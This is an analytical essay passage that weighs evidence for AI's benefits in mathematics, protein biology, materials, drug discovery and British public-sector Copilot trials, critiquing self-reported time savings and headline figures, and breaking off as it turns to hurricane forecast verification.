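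The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. If this is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published it as a four-page note and 17 million lines of computer code, not as an ordinary paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

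Nobody had to read all 17 million lines of the proof, because Alpöge wrote it for Lean, a program known as a proof assistant. In Lean, every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed logical rules, and a small core of the program checks each one. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the statement at the end of the code is really the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier that resembles it, but that takes far less reading than the proof. According to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after Alpöge's announcement.

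Not every AI proof comes in this form. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. They note that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which is low for problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

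The benefit to the public is much harder to find. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them improves the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use to break a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes time proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* data points. The new one replaces log *n* with (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 (the number of nines is approximate). For a trillion data points, that saves less than a trillionth of the work.

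Aaronson thinks anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses, and the history of encryption supports his view. Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and in 1977 it became the basis of RSA, an encryption method that people have since used to shop and bank online. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood all 372 papers would find practical uses for some of the ideas.

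Understanding these results is now the slow part. OpenAI's results included the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help. The Riemann proof also lacks a complete human explanation, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). AI models may apply the new ideas themselves, so the public might not have to wait for human mathematicians to understand them. For now, the theorems certainly add to knowledge, but they offer everyone else at most the prospect of a later benefit.

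### What AlphaFold changed in biology

Biologists have had longer to see what AI does for them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap. But measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, so scientists have done it for fewer than 0.1% of known proteins, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

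AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It compares the protein with related ones in other organisms and looks for patterns that show which parts of the chain probably sit close together. The evidence that it works came from a competition in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Organisers score the predictions out of 100 and treat 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. The winners averaged about 40 at best until 2016, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind began releasing its predictions for free in July 2021 and had posted more than 200 million a year later.

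AlphaFold's predictions can't fully replace measurements. In about 100 proteins that researchers checked closely, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in its default state, while biologists often need to know its shape when a drug is attached.

To test whether AlphaFold sped up science, Hill and Stein compared research on proteins without a known shape with research on proteins whose shapes were already known, about which AlphaFold revealed little. The proteins with known shapes, about 8% of the 546,646 studied, are the comparison group. Scientists wrote at least nine times as many papers about the average protein in this group, so the study's difference-in-differences analysis compares percentage growth instead of numbers of papers. Before 2021, research on the two groups was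 growing at similar rates. Afterwards, basic research on proteins without a known shape rose by 16 to 25% relative to the comparison group, and by 35 to 40% in 2024.

This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, as expected if it caused the shift. But the result is relative, so it doesn't show how much of the rise was extra research and how much was researchers moving from familiar proteins to neglected ones.

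The new attention has led to discoveries. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-studied protein called Tmem81 led the team to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that the egg protein recognises, and experiments confirmed this.

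By contrast, Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early drug research on the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had newly revealed. They counted published tests of whether potential drugs stick to a protein, but their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. Still, they favour a plausible explanation, which is that companies want to know a protein matters in a disease before testing thousands of molecules against it, and can't learn this from its shape alone. Basic research connecting the newly revealed proteins to diseases has increased, so drug research on them may follow.

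AI seems to have broadened research on proteins, though some critics had worried that it would narrow science by drawing researchers to subjects with plenty of data. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of laboratory measurements dealing with new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and that the fall stopped after AlphaFold came out. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The break could have other causes, but it appeared only in papers that cite AlphaFold, and mainly for proteins where its predictions are reliable. Sun and colleagues suggest that a tool widens a field when it adds most where little is known. Many AI tools may instead add most where much is already known, so the result may not hold for them.

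### How DeepMind reports AlphaFold's benefits

DeepMind cites an evaluation by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared scientists who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology, the study of protein shapes, and with scientists who built on other leading methods. DeepMind supported the work, and the lab says it kept full control of the methodology.

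Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more laboratory measurements of protein shapes than the baseline, but published only 2.5% more papers. Patents were 23 to 34% more likely to cite their work, about the same as for other leading methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers, but acknowledge that their study can't show that AlphaFold caused these differences, because better-funded or more ambitious scientists may have adopted it first.

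Hill and Stein found no clear change in the total number of proteins measured. This result and the 45% rise can both be right, because papers citing AlphaFold accounted for 20.5% of the structures submitted in 2024, according to Sun and colleagues. If AlphaFold had raised those scientists' output by 45%, the field's total would be only about 7% higher, which could easily be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations. Alternatively, AlphaFold may have added nothing to the total, and the most productive laboratories may simply have adopted it first.

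Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that more than 200,000 papers "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology", but most of those papers don't cite AlphaFold. The evaluation found nearly 41,000 that do, and about 68% of these (28,000) used it in their methods. The rest of the 200,000 cite a paper that cites AlphaFold, or one further along the chain of citations. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that counting citations this way probably overstates how much scientists use the tool.

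DeepMind also reported that research linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. That is true of papers, but the evaluation found no significant increase for the researchers or laboratories that adopted AlphaFold. The doubling also starts from a low base, since the evaluation counted only 267 clinical articles directly linked to AlphaFold by March 2025. Nor do citations show that patients are healthier. AlphaFold is a major scientific tool with solid evidence behind it, and the figure of 28,000 papers in under four years is impressive without the claim about clinical citations.

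### Two claims about new materials

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules that exist in nature, so the only question is whether the shapes are right. Predicting new materials is riskier because a material may be impossible to make, or useless once made. In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, and called this equal to "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". GNoME estimates a crystal's energy, which indicates whether it would hold together or break down into something else. About 380,000 of the crystals looked stable enough to be worth trying to make.

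Two materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, reviewed part of the list and published a critique in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them poor candidates for batteries or solar panels. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use.

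The critique is sometimes exaggerated too. Open Forum's *AI ‘nothingburgers’* (2026) reported that experts had dismissed the study as hallucinations, but Cheetham and Seshadri considered the method sound and expected that some compounds in the list were novel. DeepMind could also cite 736 predicted crystals that other laboratories had made independently. The claim about GNoME's capability holds up fairly well, but "800 years of knowledge" is the wrong measure because it counts a predicted crystal as equal to one that somebody has made and tested.

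On the same day, researchers in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, guided by AI and by predictions from DeepMind and others. A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was new. In about two-thirds of cases, they argued, the robot had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted. The robot could mix and heat powders without help, but the software that identified the products misidentified known compounds as new ones.

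The second claim was about AI's effect on scientists. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to its teams in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company developed 17% more product prototypes. Newspapers covered the results, other researchers cited them, and two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

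In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned whether the experiment could have happened as described. Acemoglu and Autor took the concerns to MIT, which reviewed the paper. In May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Privacy rules kept the university from giving details of the review.

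The paper attracted so much attention partly because it seemed to supply the missing evidence. It reported a staggered rollout in random order, which is one of the strongest designs available, and its results followed AI's effect from discovery to products. Readers who judged the study by its design alone would have trusted it, but they could not confirm that the experiment had taken place, because the company was anonymous and nobody outside could inspect the data. The 44% figure still appears in articles and presentations written before May 2025, and it should carry no weight.

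### Drugs designed with AI

A drug candidate has to pass three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests whether it is safe, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests whether it works in a large group of patients. The best-known candidate designed with AI is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. According to *AI Meets IPF*, an article by the trial's researchers, rentosertib was the first drug in a clinical trial for which AI had both picked the protein to target and designed the molecule.

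The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. A computer assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were getting. BiopharmaTrend reported that patients who took the highest daily dose, 60 mg, all at once could breathe out 98.4 ml more air after a deep breath than at the start, while patients on placebo lost 20.3 ml. The difference of 119 ml is large for this disease, since patients on placebo in bigger trials have lost roughly 200 ml in a year.

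But these two groups had only 18 and 17 patients. Xu and colleagues, who published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, give an interval of 11 to 186 ml for the gain with the drug and −116 to 76 ml for the change with placebo. Together these imply an interval for the difference from about 10 ml in the placebo's favour to nearly 250 ml in the drug's. The trial's primary outcome was safety, and the 60 mg group had the best result of three. Singling out the best group tends to exaggerate an effect. The finding justifies a larger trial, but a phase 2a trial isn't designed to show more than that.

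Other drugs for the disease have looked equally good at this stage. Taladegib, an older molecule that Eli Lilly first developed, also improved lung function in a phase 2a trial, HCPLive (2025) reported. In a 12-week trial of another drug, ziritaxestat, with 23 patients, lung capacity rose slightly with the drug and fell with placebo. But ziritaxestat did no better than placebo in two later phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients, Maher and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023.

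When the rentosertib results came out in mid-2025, the trial's researchers said that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing. The most advanced candidate since then is probably zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Its owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had beaten placebo in two phase 3 trials and that the company would apply for approval. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug, because its inventors relied heavily on physics-based simulations of molecules and used machine learning to help sort the candidates. Under a loose enough definition, companies could credit AI with most new drugs, since nearly all laboratories now use some form of it.

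Success rates offer a broader test. Jayatunga and colleagues, writing in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024, followed molecules discovered with AI up to the end of 2023:

| | AI-discovered molecules that succeeded | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | About the same |

The phase 1 result suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, though some of the companies may have chosen well-understood targets, where the risk is lower. The phase 2 result is based on ten molecules, and its 95% interval runs from 12 to 74%, so AI could be making drugs much more or much less likely to work. If phase 2 results turn out to be no better than usual, the likely reason is that AI has so far improved the design of molecules more than the choice of targets.

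The best-supported case of AI benefiting patients through a drug involves baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI identified it as a drug that might help against Covid-19, using software that searches a large network of medical facts, some of them extracted from papers by machine learning. In the later RECOVERY trial, about half of 8,156 hospital patients received baricitinib. Within 28 days, 12% of the patients given the drug had died, compared with 14% of the others, a relative reduction of 13% after adjusting for age (confidence interval 1 to 23%). Doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system, so someone might well have tested baricitinib without the software. It was ready for use quickly because decades of earlier work had already made it a safe, approved pill.

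### Could most diseases be gone within a decade?

Amodei forecasts that cancer and other major diseases will be relics in less than a decade, but according to Hill and Stein, getting from studying a protein to an approved drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. Most projects fail, and one that starts today and succeeds at that pace would produce an approved drug between 2036 and 2041.

AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing rentosertib's target to a molecule ready for safety testing, which usually takes several years. But that molecule was ready in early 2021, and more than four years later the drug had completed a trial with 71 people. Even if the early work had taken no time at all, patients would have had the drug at most about 18 months sooner.

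The best reply is that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only a little. Amodei made this argument in his 2024 essay, and the sample-size formula for trials supports it, since a drug that works three times as well needs only a ninth as many patients. Strong drugs have been approved quickly before. Scientists published the structure of a key HIV protein in 1989, and regulators approved saquinavir, a drug that blocks it, in 1995. Regulators hurried because people were dying, and drugs of this class cut the amount of virus in patients' blood so sharply that the benefit was clear. AI could also help trials recruit suitable patients and finish their paperwork sooner.

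Part of the wait for a new drug doesn't depend on how well it works. Ruling out rare side effects takes many patients. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need about 3,000 patients to show that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. Other effects take time to appear. Researchers can't show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds until a good many of those on placebo have become ill, unless they find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts the disease. AI might help find such signs, but confirming that they predict the disease also takes years of follow-up.

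A few striking cures by 2036 are quite possible, especially for diseases where a treatment works quickly and visibly, or where a strong candidate is already in trials. Ending most disease by then would require nearly everything to go right at once, including getting treatments to people. Pills that cure more than nine in ten cases of hepatitis C within about three months have existed since 2014. But the World Health Organization estimates that 50 million people still had the infection in 2022, and that only about a fifth of those who needed the pills had received them.

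## Do governments' time-saving figures show better public services?

Getting medicines to patients is a job for health services, which, like the rest of government, run on letters, forms and meetings. Many public bodies are now buying AI to speed up this paperwork. In Britain the best-documented example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts documents, summarises long email chains and writes up meetings. Five British trials have produced these figures for the time it saves:

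| Trial | Staff with Copilot | Time saved per person | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 | 26 minutes a day | Users' estimates |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Small savings on most tasks | Users' diaries |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 19 minutes a day | Surveys of users and non-users |
| HM Revenue & Customs | 3,000 | About 60 minutes a week | Users' estimates, adjusted |
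| NHS | Over 30,000 | 43 minutes a day | Case studies |

All five rely on what staff said about their own time, and none measures the service the public receives. Copilot probably saves office staff some time, but the better evidence suggests 10 to 20 minutes a day, much less than 43.

### Where the 26 minutes came from

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran the cross-government trial in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Towards the end, it asked staff how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The GDS report *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) took the midpoint of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes and averaged the results. That gave 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

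Counting "more than an hour" as exactly an hour was a cautious choice. A bigger problem is that only 7,115 of the 20,000 licence holders answered, and they seem to have been keener than the rest. Only 2% of them said they didn't use Copilot, while usage logs showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be 9 minutes. That is too low, because many non-respondents were using Copilot, so the average estimate across all licence holders would probably be between 9 and 26 minutes.

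Those estimates could also be wrong. In METR's study, programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. GDS's trial had no comparison group that could have revealed such an error. GDS did label the savings as self-reported, and advised readers to consider them alongside other research on how reliable such figures are.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial but evaluated its 1,000 licences separately and more strictly. It asked staff to keep a diary of every task they used Copilot for in one week. It counted the time spent on a task as a loss if staff didn't use what Copilot produced, or if they did the task only because they had Copilot. The second rule may be too harsh, since a task staff would otherwise have skipped can still be worth doing.

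Even so, staff saved a little time on most kinds of task, especially written ones. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot, although those results come from only 14 and 22 diary entries. About a third of licence holders returned a diary, and they recorded 1,424 uses in total, or four to five each. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each use would have to save nearly half an hour. Staff probably forgot to record some quick uses, but 26 minutes still looks high for this department.

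The department found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no difference, but the department had interviewed only six of them. The finding is a good reason not to claim a productivity gain, but it doesn't rule one out.

Staff in both evaluations liked Copilot. In the cross-government survey, 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it, and neurodiverse staff in the Department for Business and Trade were significantly more satisfied than their colleagues. These benefits matter to staff, but satisfaction is a poor guide to how much a tool changes someone's work. In Australia's government-wide trial, 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot, but only one in three used it daily, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. The participants had also volunteered, as the agency acknowledges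 in *Methodological limitations*.

### Ten minutes or nineteen?

Unlike the other two, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, included a comparison group in its survey. It surveyed 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who didn't, choosing the second group to match the first by grade and business area. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares how much time the two groups said they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

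DWP gave out the licences first come, first served, often after a manager or colleague had put someone forward. Users might therefore have differed from non-users before they ever opened Copilot, and DWP had no earlier data with which to check. Instead, the analysts adjusted the comparison for one characteristic after another:

| Adjusted for | Estimated saving (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
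| Nothing | 10 minutes (7 to 12) |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, type of job and health | 11 minutes (9 to 14) |
| All of those and interest in AI | 19 minutes (17 to 22) |
| All of those and experience with AI tools | 19 minutes (17 to 22) |

The headline figure of 19 minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the adjustment for people's interest in AI. DWP argues that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example because they enjoy refining an email, so a simple comparison understates the time Copilot saves them. That may be right, but DWP asked about interest in AI after people had been using Copilot for months, and finding it useful may have made some of them more interested. Adjusting for something the tool itself has changed can introduce bias as well as remove it. DWP acknowledges this problem, and it had committed to the full set of adjustments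 before collecting any data, so it didn't pick the version with the best result.

It is also unclear what the 19-minute figure measures. DWP's estimates for individual tasks range from 9 minutes a day for writing up meetings to 26 for searching for information, and 19 is their average. If staff saved that much on every task, Copilot would free up 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users told DWP that it saved them more than an hour. The estimates also include 19 minutes a day saved on scheduling meetings, a task that took longer with Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade. The most likely explanation is that people are bad at judging how long they spend on small tasks. The comparison is some evidence that Copilot saves time, but multiplying 19 minutes by the number of civil servants would not give a reliable total.

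News coverage of the result left out these complications. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reported that staff saved 19 minutes a day, and quoted Microsoft's UK chief executive, Darren Hardman, saying that Copilot "turns minutes saved into impact delivered". The trial covered only head-office staff. Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public, didn't have Copilot, so the trial had little chance of showing any impact on the people DWP serves.

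### Random allocation and measured time

To avoid relying on keen volunteers, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), gave out 3,000 Copilot licences at random. Participants reported saving about an hour a week, or 12 minutes a day, after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered its survey, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. Random allocation makes the participants more typical of the whole workforce, but it doesn't make their estimates more accurate.

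*HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reported that HMRC was starting with 32,000 Copilot licences and would have 50,000 in 2026. The projected saving after a pilot was two million hours a year. Spread over 50,000 people and about 225 working days, that is about 11 minutes a day each.

The best measurements of how much time Copilot saves come from private companies. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a 2025 working paper by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 6,000 office workers, half of whom were randomly given Copilot. Software logs recorded how long everyone spent on email, documents and meetings over six months. Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.4 hours a week less on email, about 17 minutes a day, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft. However, the study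 has a randomly assigned comparison group and doesn't rely on anyone's memory, so it is stronger evidence that Copilot saves time than any of the government trials. Like those trials, it can't show whether anyone outside the office benefited.

Governments have published larger figures for other tools. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 British public bodies tried AI coding assistants and reported saving 56 minutes a day, according to Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. In *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025), GDS said it had designed the trial to produce "real, measurable metrics", but the 56 minutes came from participants' own estimates. Pennsylvania reported in 2025 that 175 employees in a ChatGPT pilot saved an average of 95 minutes a day. That figure was also self-reported, and it covered only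 the days on which they used ChatGPT. An employee who saved 95 minutes by using it one day a week would average 19 minutes a day over a five-day week.

### The NHS's 43 minutes

The largest British claim is about the health service. In October 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care announced in *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* that Copilot could save NHS staff an average of 43 minutes a day, or five weeks a year. More than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations had taken part. The department added that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. (The five weeks are generous too. They require someone to work all 260 weekdays in a year. With ordinary holidays, 43 minutes a day comes to a little over four weeks.)

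The two main figures, 43 minutes saved per person per day and 400,000 hours saved per month in total, are inconsistent. The announcement bases its estimate of the money saved on 100,000 users. If the 400,000 hours refer to the same users, each would save four hours a month, or 12 minutes a day over 20 working days. At 43 minutes a day, they would save more than 1.4 million hours a month.

The 400,000 hours would match 43 minutes a day if only about 28,000 people had Copilot, which is close to the size of the trial. But the department presented the total as the result of a full rollout, and the parts it listed don't come from 43 minutes a day at all:

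| | Hours saved a month | Number a month | Saving on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking notes in Teams meetings | 83,333 | 1 million meetings | 5 minutes |
| Summarising emails | 271,000 | 10.3 million emails | 1.6 minutes |
| Not specified | 13,200 | | |
| Total | 367,533 | | |

The total is about 32,000 hours short of the announced maximum. The 83,333 hours for meetings is exactly a million meetings at five minutes each, so somebody appears to have assumed that Copilot saved five minutes per meeting and multiplied. The calculation can't confirm that assumption, though it might be reasonable. It also uses meeting and email totals for the whole NHS, so it appears to include savings for people who wouldn't have Copilot.

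Office Watch's *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"?* traces the 43 minutes to a report by Accenture, a consultancy whose business includes helping organisations install Copilot. The magazine Private Eye covered the report after a freedom of information request. The figure came from 86 case studies, fewer than 0.3% of the people in the trial. Staff estimated their own savings, and the participating organisations had put the cases forward as successes. Elsewhere the report gave savings of 33 minutes a day and four hours a month. Four hours a month is 12 minutes a day, which matches both HMRC's result and the saving that the 400,000 hours imply for 100,000 users.

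In June 2026 NHS England decided to give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and support staff, with the rollout due to finish by October. At the time, nobody had published the method behind the figure of 43 minutes saved a day, according to The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. NHS England's announcement, *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, still repeated the figure and said that staff could gain an average of two days a month, which is what 43 minutes a day adds up to. At 12 minutes a day, they would gain about half a day a month.

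If 505,000 people each saved 43 minutes a day, that would total about 7.2 million hours a month, the working time of about 48,000 full-time staff. At 12 minutes a day, the total would be 2 million hours, the working time of about 13,000. An NHS manager who planned next year's staffing around the 43-minute figure could end up badly short of people.

The lower figure might still justify the purchase. Office Watch puts the deal at around £120 million, or about £240 a person. If an hour of staff time is worth £20, each person has to save 12 hours over the life of the contract to cover that, or three months' savings at four hours a month. Training and support would add to the cost. The calculation assumes that staff put the saved hours to good use, which no trial has tested.

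### When does saved time save money?

A *cashable saving* lowers what an organisation spends. Freed time is time staff can use for something else, and it becomes a cashable saving only if the organisation then pays for less work.

Suppose a hospital has 100 medical secretaries and Copilot saves each of them 12 minutes a day. Together they save 20 hours a day, which is as much as two or three people work. If two secretaries retire and the hospital doesn't replace them, it saves two salaries. If it keeps everyone and letters to patients go out a day sooner, it saves no money, but patients get a better service. If the 12 minutes are split into gaps between phone calls, each too short to start another letter, the secretaries may have an easier day while nothing changes for the hospital or its patients. In all three cases, the secretaries would report the same time saved in a survey.

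DWP at least asked users what they did with the time. Of those who answered, 89% said they had used it for other work, and about 60% said they had used some of it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. In interviews, some said they had taken on extra projects, and others said they could now take breaks they used to skip. Using the time in these ways doesn't lower spending, but it could improve the department's work. To find out, DWP would need to measure results such as how quickly it answers letters or how often it gets a payment wrong.

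The department counted the same time twice in its NHS announcement. The department said that Copilot would let staff spend more time on frontline care, and also that it could save hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which the NHS would spend on patient care and frontline services. A hospital can have a nurse spend a freed hour on patients, or it can pay for one less hour of nursing and spend the money elsewhere, but it can't do both with the same hour.

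AI does sometimes produce cashable savings. Wisconsin's health system, for example, saved money by replacing most of its remote human scribes. But such savings usually mean that somebody loses work, which may be one reason ministers prefer to talk about freeing staff for more valuable tasks.

### The £45 billion estimate

The same confusion affects the British government's best-known savings figure. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" from improving the public sector's technology. The figure covers digital technology in general, though people often treat it as a forecast for AI. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a note to Parliament in which the minister Feryal Clark divided it into £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion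 from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

Officials estimated the potential gains in central government, the NHS and the police, then scaled the result up to the whole public sector. Councils and schools do different work from police forces, so that step alone makes the total uncertain. The government calls the £36 billion a conservative figure and puts the upper end at £72 billion. It has set no date for achieving the savings. According to Clark's note, they would need substantial investment, and officials still had to work out what the projects would cost.

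Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some quick gains from automating large, simple tasks, followed by many small ones that might each take a team a year and a half to save 1%. She doubted that anyone could ever announce that the government had reached £45 billion.

Her doubt is understandable, because most of the money would have to come from public servants' work in general. The public sector spends just over £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), so even eliminating all of that spending would fall far short of £36 billion. To turn £36 billion of productivity gains into cash, the government would have to employ many fewer people or buy much less. Otherwise, the benefit has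 to appear as better services, which someone then has to measure.

The Treasury has been more careful with the figure. It left the £45 billion out of the spending plans it published in June 2025. When an MP asked why, Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, replied that the figure was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" and consisted of both savings and productivity gains (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). The plans agreed by departments are for a smaller amount. In *Departmental Efficiency Plans*, the government expects efficiency gains of almost £14 billion a year by 2028–29, from improvements of every kind. This total also combines lower costs with better results, so not all of it is cashable either. But Parliament will be able to check these gains, because they have a deadline and each department has its own target.

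### Parliament's questions

On 5 March 2026 Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, questioned both figures in a letter to Catherine Little, the civil service's chief operating officer. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), he asked how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes, which he presumed was self-reported and might not represent the real saving. He also asked how the saved time would benefit the public sector, and whether the benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security.

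GDS had already answered the first question in June 2025, when it explained the calculation. The second is harder, and the British evaluations do little to answer it. The Department for Business and Trade said it still needed to assess value for money, and DWP's evaluation covered users' time, satisfaction and views of their own work.

Clifton-Brown also asked how the government would overcome old computer systems, poor data and a lack of skills. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied on 23 March. In a separate letter in May, it set out plans to raise the share of digital specialists in the civil service from 5% to 10% by 2030, partly through 2,000 apprenticeships, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). More specialists could help departments choose and install better tools and, if asked, measure the results.

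In 2025 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, complained that the £45 billion estimate had no timetable and relied partly on extrapolation. In June 2026 the committee concluded that the government had no detailed, measurable plan for its digital reforms. It named four obstacles to the reforms, which were hype, outdated systems, dependence on a few suppliers and reliance on foreign companies, and gave the unsupported £45 billion estimate as its example of hype. Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026) reports that the committee wants departments to publish their progress every year against a common framework for judging digital spending.

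Annual reports would help, but on their own they would only compare each year with the last. The Copilot rollout could have allowed a better comparison. NHS England planned to give each trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) a batch of licences, typically starting at around 2,000. It could have chosen at random which trusts went first and made the rest wait six months. Hospitals already record how many patients they see and how long those patients wait, so the comparison would have cost little to run. It would have needed many trusts, however, because any effect would probably be small. Twelve minutes is less than 3% of a working day, so even if staff spent every saved minute on care, a hospital could expect to treat only about 3% more patients.

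## Have weather warnings, teaching and aid improved with AI?

Storm warnings, lessons and welfare payments go straight to the public, so evaluators can check whether the storm came, what the pupil learned and who got the money. They don't have to guess how office workers used the time they saved. Of the three, weather forecasts are the easiest to check.

### How forecasters measure accuracy

Every six hours during a tropical storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of the storm's centre and the speed of its strongest winds at set times from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, it compares each forecast with a reconstruction of what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's review of 2025, defines the error in path as the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and the error in strength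 as the difference between the forecast and actual wind speeds.

Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the centre also compares its errors with those of a simple baseline, which knows only how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

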